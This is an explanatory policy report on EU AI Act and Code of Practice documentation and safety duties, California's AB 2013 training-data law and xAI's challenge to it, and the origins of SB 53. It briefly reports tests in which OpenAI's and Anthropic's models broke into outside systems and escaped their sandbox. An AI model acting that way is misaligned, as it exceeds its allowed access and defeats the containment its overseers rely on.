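Developers must tell their business customers less than they tell the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, customers can expect to learn the model's intended tasks, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats, along with the type and origin of its data and how the developer cleaned it. The annex doesn't mention computation, energy or test results. Article 53 also includes a general requirement to give customers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.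 A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model needs to know where that model is unreliable, but doesn't need to know how much electricity the training used.

These duties apply even to models far less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in the US state laws. By the rule of thumb, a model with 1 billion parameters would pass that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation, and then it has to document only the change.

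### The Code of Practice's documentation form

The voluntary Code of Practice combines the two annexes into a single form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each item mark its recipients. The form has columns for the AI Office, national authorities and business customers, but none for the public.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
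| Number of parameters | two significant figures | size band | size band |
| Training computation | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Training time | days, and days of chip use | range, such as 1–3 months | nothing |
| Amount of data | two significant figures | one significant figure | nothing |
| Energy used in training | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |
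| How the developer obtained and selected data | about 300 words | about 300 words | nothing |
| Kinds of data source | ticked boxes | ticked boxes | ticked boxes |

Developers give customers a model's size as a band, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The highest band starts at 1 trillion and has no upper limit. This seems to be less than Annex XII calls for, since it lists the "number of parameters" without mentioning bands. Under Article 53, the information given to customers is subject to trade-secret protection, which may explain why the drafters chose a range.

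The AI Office can check the exact figures against one another. Suppose a developer reports 4.0 × 10^11 parameters, 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The rule of thumb gives the same total. If the developer also reports 1.2 million chip-days on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the chips were busy 40% of the time, the hardware figures imply about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close enough to be plausible. A developer hiding its true total would have to falsify several numbers consistently. The check is harder for a model that uses only part of its network for each token, because the form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones.

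The form calls for much less detail in explanations than in numbers. It recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for key design choices. The recommended lengths for all answers meant for the AI Office total only about 2,700 words, though the office can ask for more.

Signatories send the completed form to the AI Office only when it asks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the Code, the office must give a legal basis and purpose for each request and may ask only for what it strictly needs at the time. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk product that another company built on the model. Customers receive the information intended for them without asking, and signatories must normally answer any further questions within 14 days. The Code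 encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the information.

### The open-source exemption

A developer doesn't have to prepare documentation for regulators or customers if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission adds that the developer must not monetise the model. Developers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a public training-data summary.

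The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are transparent by nature. An open model does reveal its design and parameter count, but it reveals much less about computation, energy use and how the data was selected. The AI Office may therefore find that the developer of a small open model has no file on these subjects, although the developer of a closed model of the same size would have one.

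The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer that gives its model away must give the AI Office the same documents as one that sells access, unless it persuades the Commission that the model isn't among the most advanced.

### Notification and the safety framework

Developers must tell the AI Office about models that pose systemic risk without being asked. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Annex XI also requires a larger file for such models, describing in detail the developer's tests, their results and any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

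Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The article is short, and most of the practical detail is in the Code's safety chapter. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. Signatories must always consider four risks:

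- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

Each signatory must write a safety and security framework setting out how it tests for these risks and how it decides whether they are acceptable. The company usually does this by defining tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. These forecasts could be among the most useful parts of the framework, since the regulator can learn from them what the company expects before any such model exists. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company's final approval.

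### The model report

Before a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, it must write a model report for the AI Office. Leading developers already publish system cards on many of the same subjects, but the Code requires more detail.

The report must include all the test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored the tests. It must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples can help a reader notice when a model scored low because it refused to answer or the test software failed, rather than because it lacked the ability.

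The developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For instance, if it relies on filters to stop people from getting help with a weapon, one such condition would be someone finding an easy way around the filters.

Other fields cover matters that companies rarely publish. The developer must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or testing other models. It must outline its planned techniques for improving the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. It must also report developments that affect risk more widely, such as a much more efficient architecture or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The AI Office can learn something about internal use from these answers, though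 it receives them in a report on a model that is going to market.

The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, and the developer may redact only what national security law requires. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. The chapter does not require the office to approve the release. The office could therefore receive the full evidence on a model about three weeks after the public starts using it.

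Signatories must update the report when something undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

### Outside evaluators and their access

The safety chapter also requires testing before a model's release by outsiders who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The chapter specifies the resources and access these testers need, including enough computing power and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, 20 business days is long enough for most tests.

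A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. It also doesn't need them for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which roughly means one that scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

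After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, again with an exception for similarly safe ones. Companies choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators are in a better position than METR was when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review altogether. Outside evaluation is also one of the few ways unwelcome findings could become public under the safety chapter.

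Much depends on who counts as independent and qualified. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a July workshop shows that the AI Office was still seeking advice on this almost a year after the duties began.

### Incidents and published summaries

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must also submit a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days after resolving the incident.

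The Code doesn't require signatories to publish incident reports. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. The chapter doesn't specify who decides when publication is necessary, so the developer makes the first judgement.

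METR contrasts this with the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Because the biggest developers sell in both Europe and the United States, European readers may learn more about a model's safety from documents these states require than from anything the Code makes developers publish.

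### Signatories, xAI and Meta

Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to the trade publication TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the other well-known Chinese developers are not on the list either.

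Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act, but they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". xAI has to do this for documentation and copyright, and Meta for everything. Signing mainly saves a company from having to prove that its own method is good enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", although Article 53 uses that phrase only for European harmonised standards. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

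A company outside the Code may have more freedom over how it complies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the AI Act itself does not require third-party evaluations. Meta could therefore argue that its own testing is sufficient, and the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires Meta to publish that argument, so outsiders can't readily tell whether Meta is held to a lower standard than its competitors.

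### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since 2 August 2026. It can send a formal request for information, with or without an informal dialogue first. *Article 91* of the AI Act requires each request to state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A request can cover existing documents and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance.

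If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of the model. The Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The European Commission can demand access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, and this access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer or other providers over at least the previous twelve months.

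Unlike METR, the AI Office doesn't need a company's consent for any of this, and it has other ways to check what developers write. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for business customers who want to report a model's developer.

The Commission can also require corrective measures and restrict or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. The maximum fine, as for a missing training-data summary, is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It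 also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but the law as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the 3% ceiling to them too.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In 2026, before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

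The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change the main duties. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks every passage that the package changed, and none are in Articles 53 or 91. The entry on *Article 55* in an annotated edition of the Act describes that article as unchanged since its adoption. The package did give the AI Office more to supervise by centralising oversight of AI systems built on general-purpose models.

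### The requests of August 2026

Most of what is publicly known about the first formal requests comes from Henna Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv in late August and a Commission spokesman's remarks on 1 September.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), an account of the Euractiv report by the compliance consultancy Nemko Digital, describes security requests to selected developers of the most advanced models and the copyright requests to more than 30 companies. In the security requests, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said these requests did not cover every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

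AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) cites the spokesman as saying that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. AFP links the requests to the summer's disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests. The two accounts differ on whether the figure of 30 includes all the requests or only those on copyright. The Commission has not named the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral had not replied to Euractiv when it published. The requests are a preliminary step and don't show that the Commission suspects any particular company of breaking the law.

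### The argument over public and confidential disclosure

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, argues in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information "behind closed doors", and that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure can. The coalition reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports about 13 developers. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

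These findings don't show that confidential reporting is replacing publication, though a company that has satisfied its regulator may feel less pressure to tell anyone else. Public information about use has grown, and developers that signed the Code still publish system cards. A stronger objection is that European law produces a great deal of new information, very little of which reaches the public.

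Defenders of confidentiality can reply that a regulator can see material that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish. The safety chapter's drafters expected the AI Office to gain "unique information" about how companies manage risk. The reply is persuasive for descriptions of security measures, samples from weapons tests and plans for the next six months of development. If the law made developers publish these, they would have good reason to cut them, as Anthropic did with parts of its risk report, or to describe them vaguely, and the regulator might never see the full version.

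The argument for confidentiality is much less persuasive for some of the figures in the documentation form. Knowing a model's total training computation wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and competitors can already estimate it. A rival might learn something about a developer's efficiency from the exact number, but would learn less from the order of magnitude, which the form already has a field for. The case for withholding the size band is weaker still, because developers must give it to every business customer that plans to build on the model.

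Confidential disclosure also depends on the regulator's ability to use what it receives. The drafters praised the AI Office's staff but wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following frontier developments and working out what they meant for the office. Publication would let other researchers do some of that work. It would be fairly easy to start with incident reports, because the office could publish yearly counts by type of harm without identifying a company or describing how anyone got past its safeguards. The Code does not provide for such counts.

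## California's training-data law and xAI's lawsuit against it

California also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, under a law called AB 2013 that took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law three days before it took effect. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague to follow. If xAI wins a broad ruling on the speech argument, almost any American law that makes AI developers publish information could be at risk.

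### Who must publish, and what they must cover

The law is section 3111 of California's Civil Code. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the current text in its entry *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Developers must post documentation of their training data on their websites before they make a generative AI system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The requirement applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, and it applies again each time a system is substantially modified.

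The law's definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI system. The lawyers Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) explain in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that this includes companies that fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on their own data. The newsletter Popular AI notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model and offers it to the public therefore has the same duty as OpenAI.

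The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems built for national security or defence that are available only to a federal body.

Everyone else must publish a "high-level summary of the datasets used", which has to cover 12 topics.

| | Topic | Least that the wording seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources or owners of the datasets | names or categories; the wording is unclear |
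| 2 | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | a description |
| 3 | Number of data points | a general range |
| 4 | Types of data points | types of label, or general characteristics of unlabelled data |
| 5 | Material under copyright, trademark or patent | yes or no |
| 6 | Purchased or licensed data | yes or no |
| 7 | Personal information | yes or no |
| 8 | Aggregate consumer information | yes or no |
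| 9 | Cleaning, processing or other modification | yes or no, with the purpose |
| 10 | Period of collection | dates, and whether collection continues |
| 11 | First use in development | dates |
| 12 | Synthetic data | yes or no |

California has no official form like the European template, so a developer can choose how wide to make its ranges and doesn't have to list the websites it crawled. The 12 topics are a minimum, because the summary must include them but is "not limited to" them.

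How much developers must disclose depends on the term "high-level", which the law doesn't define. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", but legislators replaced this with the less burdensome wording, according to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup. The firm takes the change as a sign that legislators knew a detailed account could let competitors work out which data a developer had used. But it doubts that one summary of all the datasets is enough.

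Suppose a developer trained its model on an archive of web pages, a newspaper's licensed back issues and its own users' conversations. It could mention all 12 topics in either a collective summary or a separate entry for each dataset. The collective summary could list the sources as "public websites, commercial partners and users" and answer yes to the questions about copyright, licences and personal information. Readers would need the separate entries to learn which newspaper had licensed its back issues and whether the personal information came from the conversations, the web pages or both.

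AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, also points out that it has no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets. Enforcement would probably come through California's general Unfair Competition Law, which lets the state sue businesses for unlawful practices and seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to decide what counts as one violation of AB 2013, and for a company of OpenAI's size, that decision could determine whether the penalty is trivial or serious. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money from the fund attached to the Unfair Competition Law to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

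### OpenAI's disclosure against the 12 topics

OpenAI's California disclosure covers its systems together. According to Popular AI, it groups the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

The answer on synthetic data (topic 12) is complete, because the law requires developers to say only whether they used any. The answer on sources (topic 1) is vague because it gives categories instead of names, though a court might accept them as "high-level". The approximate starting year for data collection (topic 10) is also vague for a company that has released many models since then. The mention of partnerships partly answers topic 6, on purchased or licensed data, and readers can infer that information from users includes some personal information (topic 7).

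Grouping the systems together is a larger weakness than any single vague answer, because readers can't tell which of these categories OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, or in what period. xAI's disclosure also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who suspects that a developer trained on her drawings. Such a summary would give her at best a source and a range of dates to check, because AB 2013 does not require a searchable list of works.

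### xAI's three claims

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025 against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. It set out its case more fully in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to suspend enforcement against the company while the lawsuit continued.

The first claim rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI says it has trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. A trade secret has value only while it is secret, so xAI argues that California would destroy its property by forcing it to publish this information, just as if the state had seized it. xAI also argues that it would win under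 a more flexible test, in which courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI began developing models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. The law gives xAI no compensation and no way to mark information as confidential.

California's lawyers answer that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

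xAI's second claim is that California is compelling speech. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which the Supreme Court has applied to statements of fact. In one case that xAI relies on, the Court struck down a law requiring professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of the money went to charity. xAI also cites a 2024 victory by X Corp., Musk's social-media company, against a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate content. xAI adds that AB 2013 favours some viewpoints over others, since the law exempts models for aviation and defence but not, for example, models for creative writing. It also argues that consumers gain nothing from the disclosures because they care how a model performs, which they can learn from tests and model cards.

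In its appeal brief, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state says they contain facts that help people choose between products and judge where a model's biases or limitations might come from.

xAI's third claim is that the law is unconstitutionally vague. It doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", so a dataset might be one website or everything public on the internet. xAI complains that it cannot know whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". It also points out that one clause refers to data used to train a system and another to data used in its "development", which could be a much larger set.

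This last complaint has some merit, as the difference between the collective summary and the dataset-by-dataset one shows. But the law's vagueness seems a better reason for California to issue guidance than for a court to strike the law down, especially while the state has not tried to penalise anyone for misreading it.

### How strictly the courts review compelled speech

American courts review laws about speech more or less strictly according to the kind of speech involved, and much of xAI's case depends on which standard applies.

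Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law fails if a less restrictive measure would work, and most laws reviewed under this standard fail. Intermediate scrutiny, which usually applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest without being more extensive than necessary. A more lenient standard, named *Zauderer* after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, covers some duties to disclose plain facts about a product or service. Such a duty can stand if it is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

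xAI wants strict scrutiny. California wants the most lenient test, as does Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group supporting the state, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The article calls the company SpaceXAI, its new name. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief from that institute, which works on free speech, also arguing for a relaxed standard wherever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

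The summaries are not advertisements, so it is not obvious that they count as commercial speech. LASST's brief with 28 scholars and groups, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell. The most helpful precedent for this view is *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the same reading for an Oregon law on drug prices. The court treated "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market as commercial speech, but did not decide whether intermediate scrutiny or the lenient *Zauderer* test applied.

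### Judge Bernal's refusal of an injunction

Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge in California, refused xAI's request to block the state's training-data law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail.

xAI won one preliminary point. California had argued that the company had no standing to sue, meaning no sufficient stake in the dispute. But xAI had published a limited disclosure on 30 December 2025 and plainly didn't want to publish more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. Bernal held that this was enough of a threat for the case to continue.

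Bernal found xAI's complaint too abstract on trade secrets. The company described how datasets in general can give a developer an advantage, but conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI may do better if it returns with more specific allegations.

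The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal started from the rule that a law forcing a company to address the public directly generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He concluded that these summaries probably are commercial, because they help people decide which model to use. He also rejected xAI's argument that California was trying to influence models' output by exposing "biased" data. The language xAI quoted about biases came from a labour federation's advocacy, not from the statute or any legislator.

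Bernal therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it implausible that no consumer could use information about training data, but he had too little evidence to settle whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but to get a preliminary injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. A list of topics can give fair warning even if it isn't exhaustive. Some questions remain open, including whether a company must describe the data behind a model it licensed, but xAI had not alleged that it was in that position.

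### Would the summaries help a rival?

A rival would most like to know what a developer discovered through work or luck, such as an unusual source that improves the model, the best proportions for mixing sources, or a way to filter out bad data. xAI's motion gives legal data as an example. Most developers would probably use the courts' own websites, but one might also think of the free legal database Justia or the Government Publishing Office. If that developer had to name those sources publicly, others could collect the same documents.

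AB 2013 requires few details of this sort. It does not mention proportions. A developer must disclose whether it cleaned or processed the data and for what purpose, but not how, so it could say that it removed duplicates and incomplete entries without revealing its filters. It can give the number of data points as a broad range. Even in its motion, xAI does not list the collection dates or the dates of first use among its secrets, and it objects to the yes-or-no topics only if California wants more than a yes or no.

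On the remaining question, about sources, xAI has a real argument if the law requires developers to name them. Listing Justia in a summary would give away the advantage in xAI's example, but mentioning "publicly available legal documents" would not. In its reply brief on appeal, xAI argued that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of sources. This seems right for small, specialised sources but is hard to believe of the public web, which every large developer already copies.

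xAI's complaint also relies on orders from copyright cases in which courts protected AI companies' training data as highly confidential. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* quotes one designation as "Attorneys' Eyes Only". But those orders covered the training data itself, which is much more revealing than a summary of it.

xAI's own disclosure is awkward for its case. The company describes it as a "high-level, limited disclosure that does not reveal its trade secrets". If that document satisfies AB 2013, xAI has complied and lost nothing. Its claim depends on the chance that California will demand more. The state could have removed much of that fear by accepting the disclosure as adequate, but it would then have conceded that developers can comply by publishing a few broad categories.

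A related difficulty for California's defence is that more general summaries are less likely to expose trade secrets but also less useful for choosing between models. OpenAI and xAI both report using public internet data and material from third parties, which gives a customer almost no reason to prefer either one. California could avoid this problem by asking for details that matter to users but have little value to rivals. For instance, a clear answer on whether a developer trains on conversations would help a customer decide whether to type confidential information into its chatbot, but a competitor would learn little from it.

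### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a brief that called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued that the only interest California had asserted before Bernal was "consumer curiosity", which even he had considered insufficient. On xAI's account, he refused the injunction because the state might find a better justification later.

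xAI's best argument on appeal is probably that gaps in the evidence should count against California, because intermediate scrutiny requires the state to justify the law. California replied in July that AB 2013 serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question arises because the law's list of topics is open-ended and consumers might like to know almost anything about a product. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

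### The climate disclosure ruling

Nine days before that hearing, a different panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require large companies to publish information about climate change. The court again had to decide only whether to block the laws while a lawsuit continued, and it treated them differently based on the kind of statement each required.

SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three categories of greenhouse-gas emissions: Scope 1, from sources they own or control; Scope 2, from the energy they buy; and Scope 3, from suppliers, customers and others they don't control. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The court estimated that 1,971 companies fall under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261, according to The Dispute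 Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

| Duty | Kind of speech | Test applied | Result for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | commercial | intermediate | in force |
| Scope 3 emissions | noncommercial | strict | likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-risk reports | noncommercial | strict | likely unconstitutional |

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of these reports to "product warnings in capital markets". The court also noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse California's climate policy. It treated Scope 3 figures differently because they concern other people's conduct. A company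 must either collect these figures from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify requiring companies to report them.

The court objected to the risk reports because companies would have to make predictions and judgements. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have to assess possible future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and how climate change should influence their strategy. The court saw these assessments as subjective views on a politically contested subject, and thought the state could seek them by less restrictive means, such as encouraging companies to report voluntarily.

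A published opinion from one Ninth Circuit panel generally binds later panels, so the judges in xAI's case will probably have to follow this reasoning or explain why it doesn't apply. On the whole, the reasoning favours California, because most of AB 2013's topics concern past facts about a developer's own product that people can use when deciding whether to buy it. The law doesn't require a developer to call its data biased or apologise for using copyrighted books. The ruling also suggests a limit that California could offer in answer to Judge Forrest. Under that limit, the state could require facts about a company's own product that bear on a transaction, but would need a much stronger justification to require opinions or information about others.

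The comparison is imperfect, partly because emissions are a measured quantity and a "high-level summary" is not. The business groups in the climate case also made no trade-secret claim, so the ruling doesn't help California with that part of xAI's lawsuit. If California read AB 2013 as requiring companies to describe the training data behind models they license from others, that duty would look more like Scope 3, because those companies would depend on information that others hold.

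California's evidence that its training-data law works may also matter. The court credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by roughly 7% to 8%. It rejected California's separate argument that the emissions law prevented misleading statements, because the record didn't support it. California has no comparable measurement of what training-data summaries achieve, and their effect may be hard to measure when they are as general as OpenAI's and xAI's.

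The court could also block one part of AB 2013 and leave the rest in force if the parts are severable, meaning the law can work without the blocked part. The appeals court sent the question of SB 253's severability back to the district judge, who has not yet decided it and could still block the Scope 1 and 2 reports along with Scope 3.

Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich of LASST thinks the courts are likely to favour California. But according to Transformer, even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suits that could delay such laws. The climate decision suggests that a win for California on AB 2013 would not fully protect the frontier-safety laws. A developer that has to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe must predict uncertain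 events, much like a company reporting its climate risks. The state can reply that the developer is assessing its own product and may use its own methods, which makes the duty more like an ordinary safety disclosure. The state's case would be stronger still for requirements to disclose test results or report incidents that have already happened.

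## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and model reports

SB 53 took effect on the same day as AB 2013. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, whereas AB 2013 requires every developer to address the same 12 topics. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

### From SB 1047 to a disclosure law

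SB 53 replaced a stricter 2024 bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and maintain a kill switch. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight members of Congress from California called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

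Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Their guiding principle was "trust but verify". Developers have most of the technical knowledge, so they would decide how to manage the risks and disclose what they did, and the government would check. In July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he would turn SB 53 into a transparency law based on the experts' recommendations.

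Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the concessions to opponents in a September analysis. Legislators dropped independent audits and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made developers' assessments of risks from internal use confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI lobbied against it.

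Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He had objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the most expensive models, and SB 53 has the same limit. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model has to meet.

### Two tiers of developer

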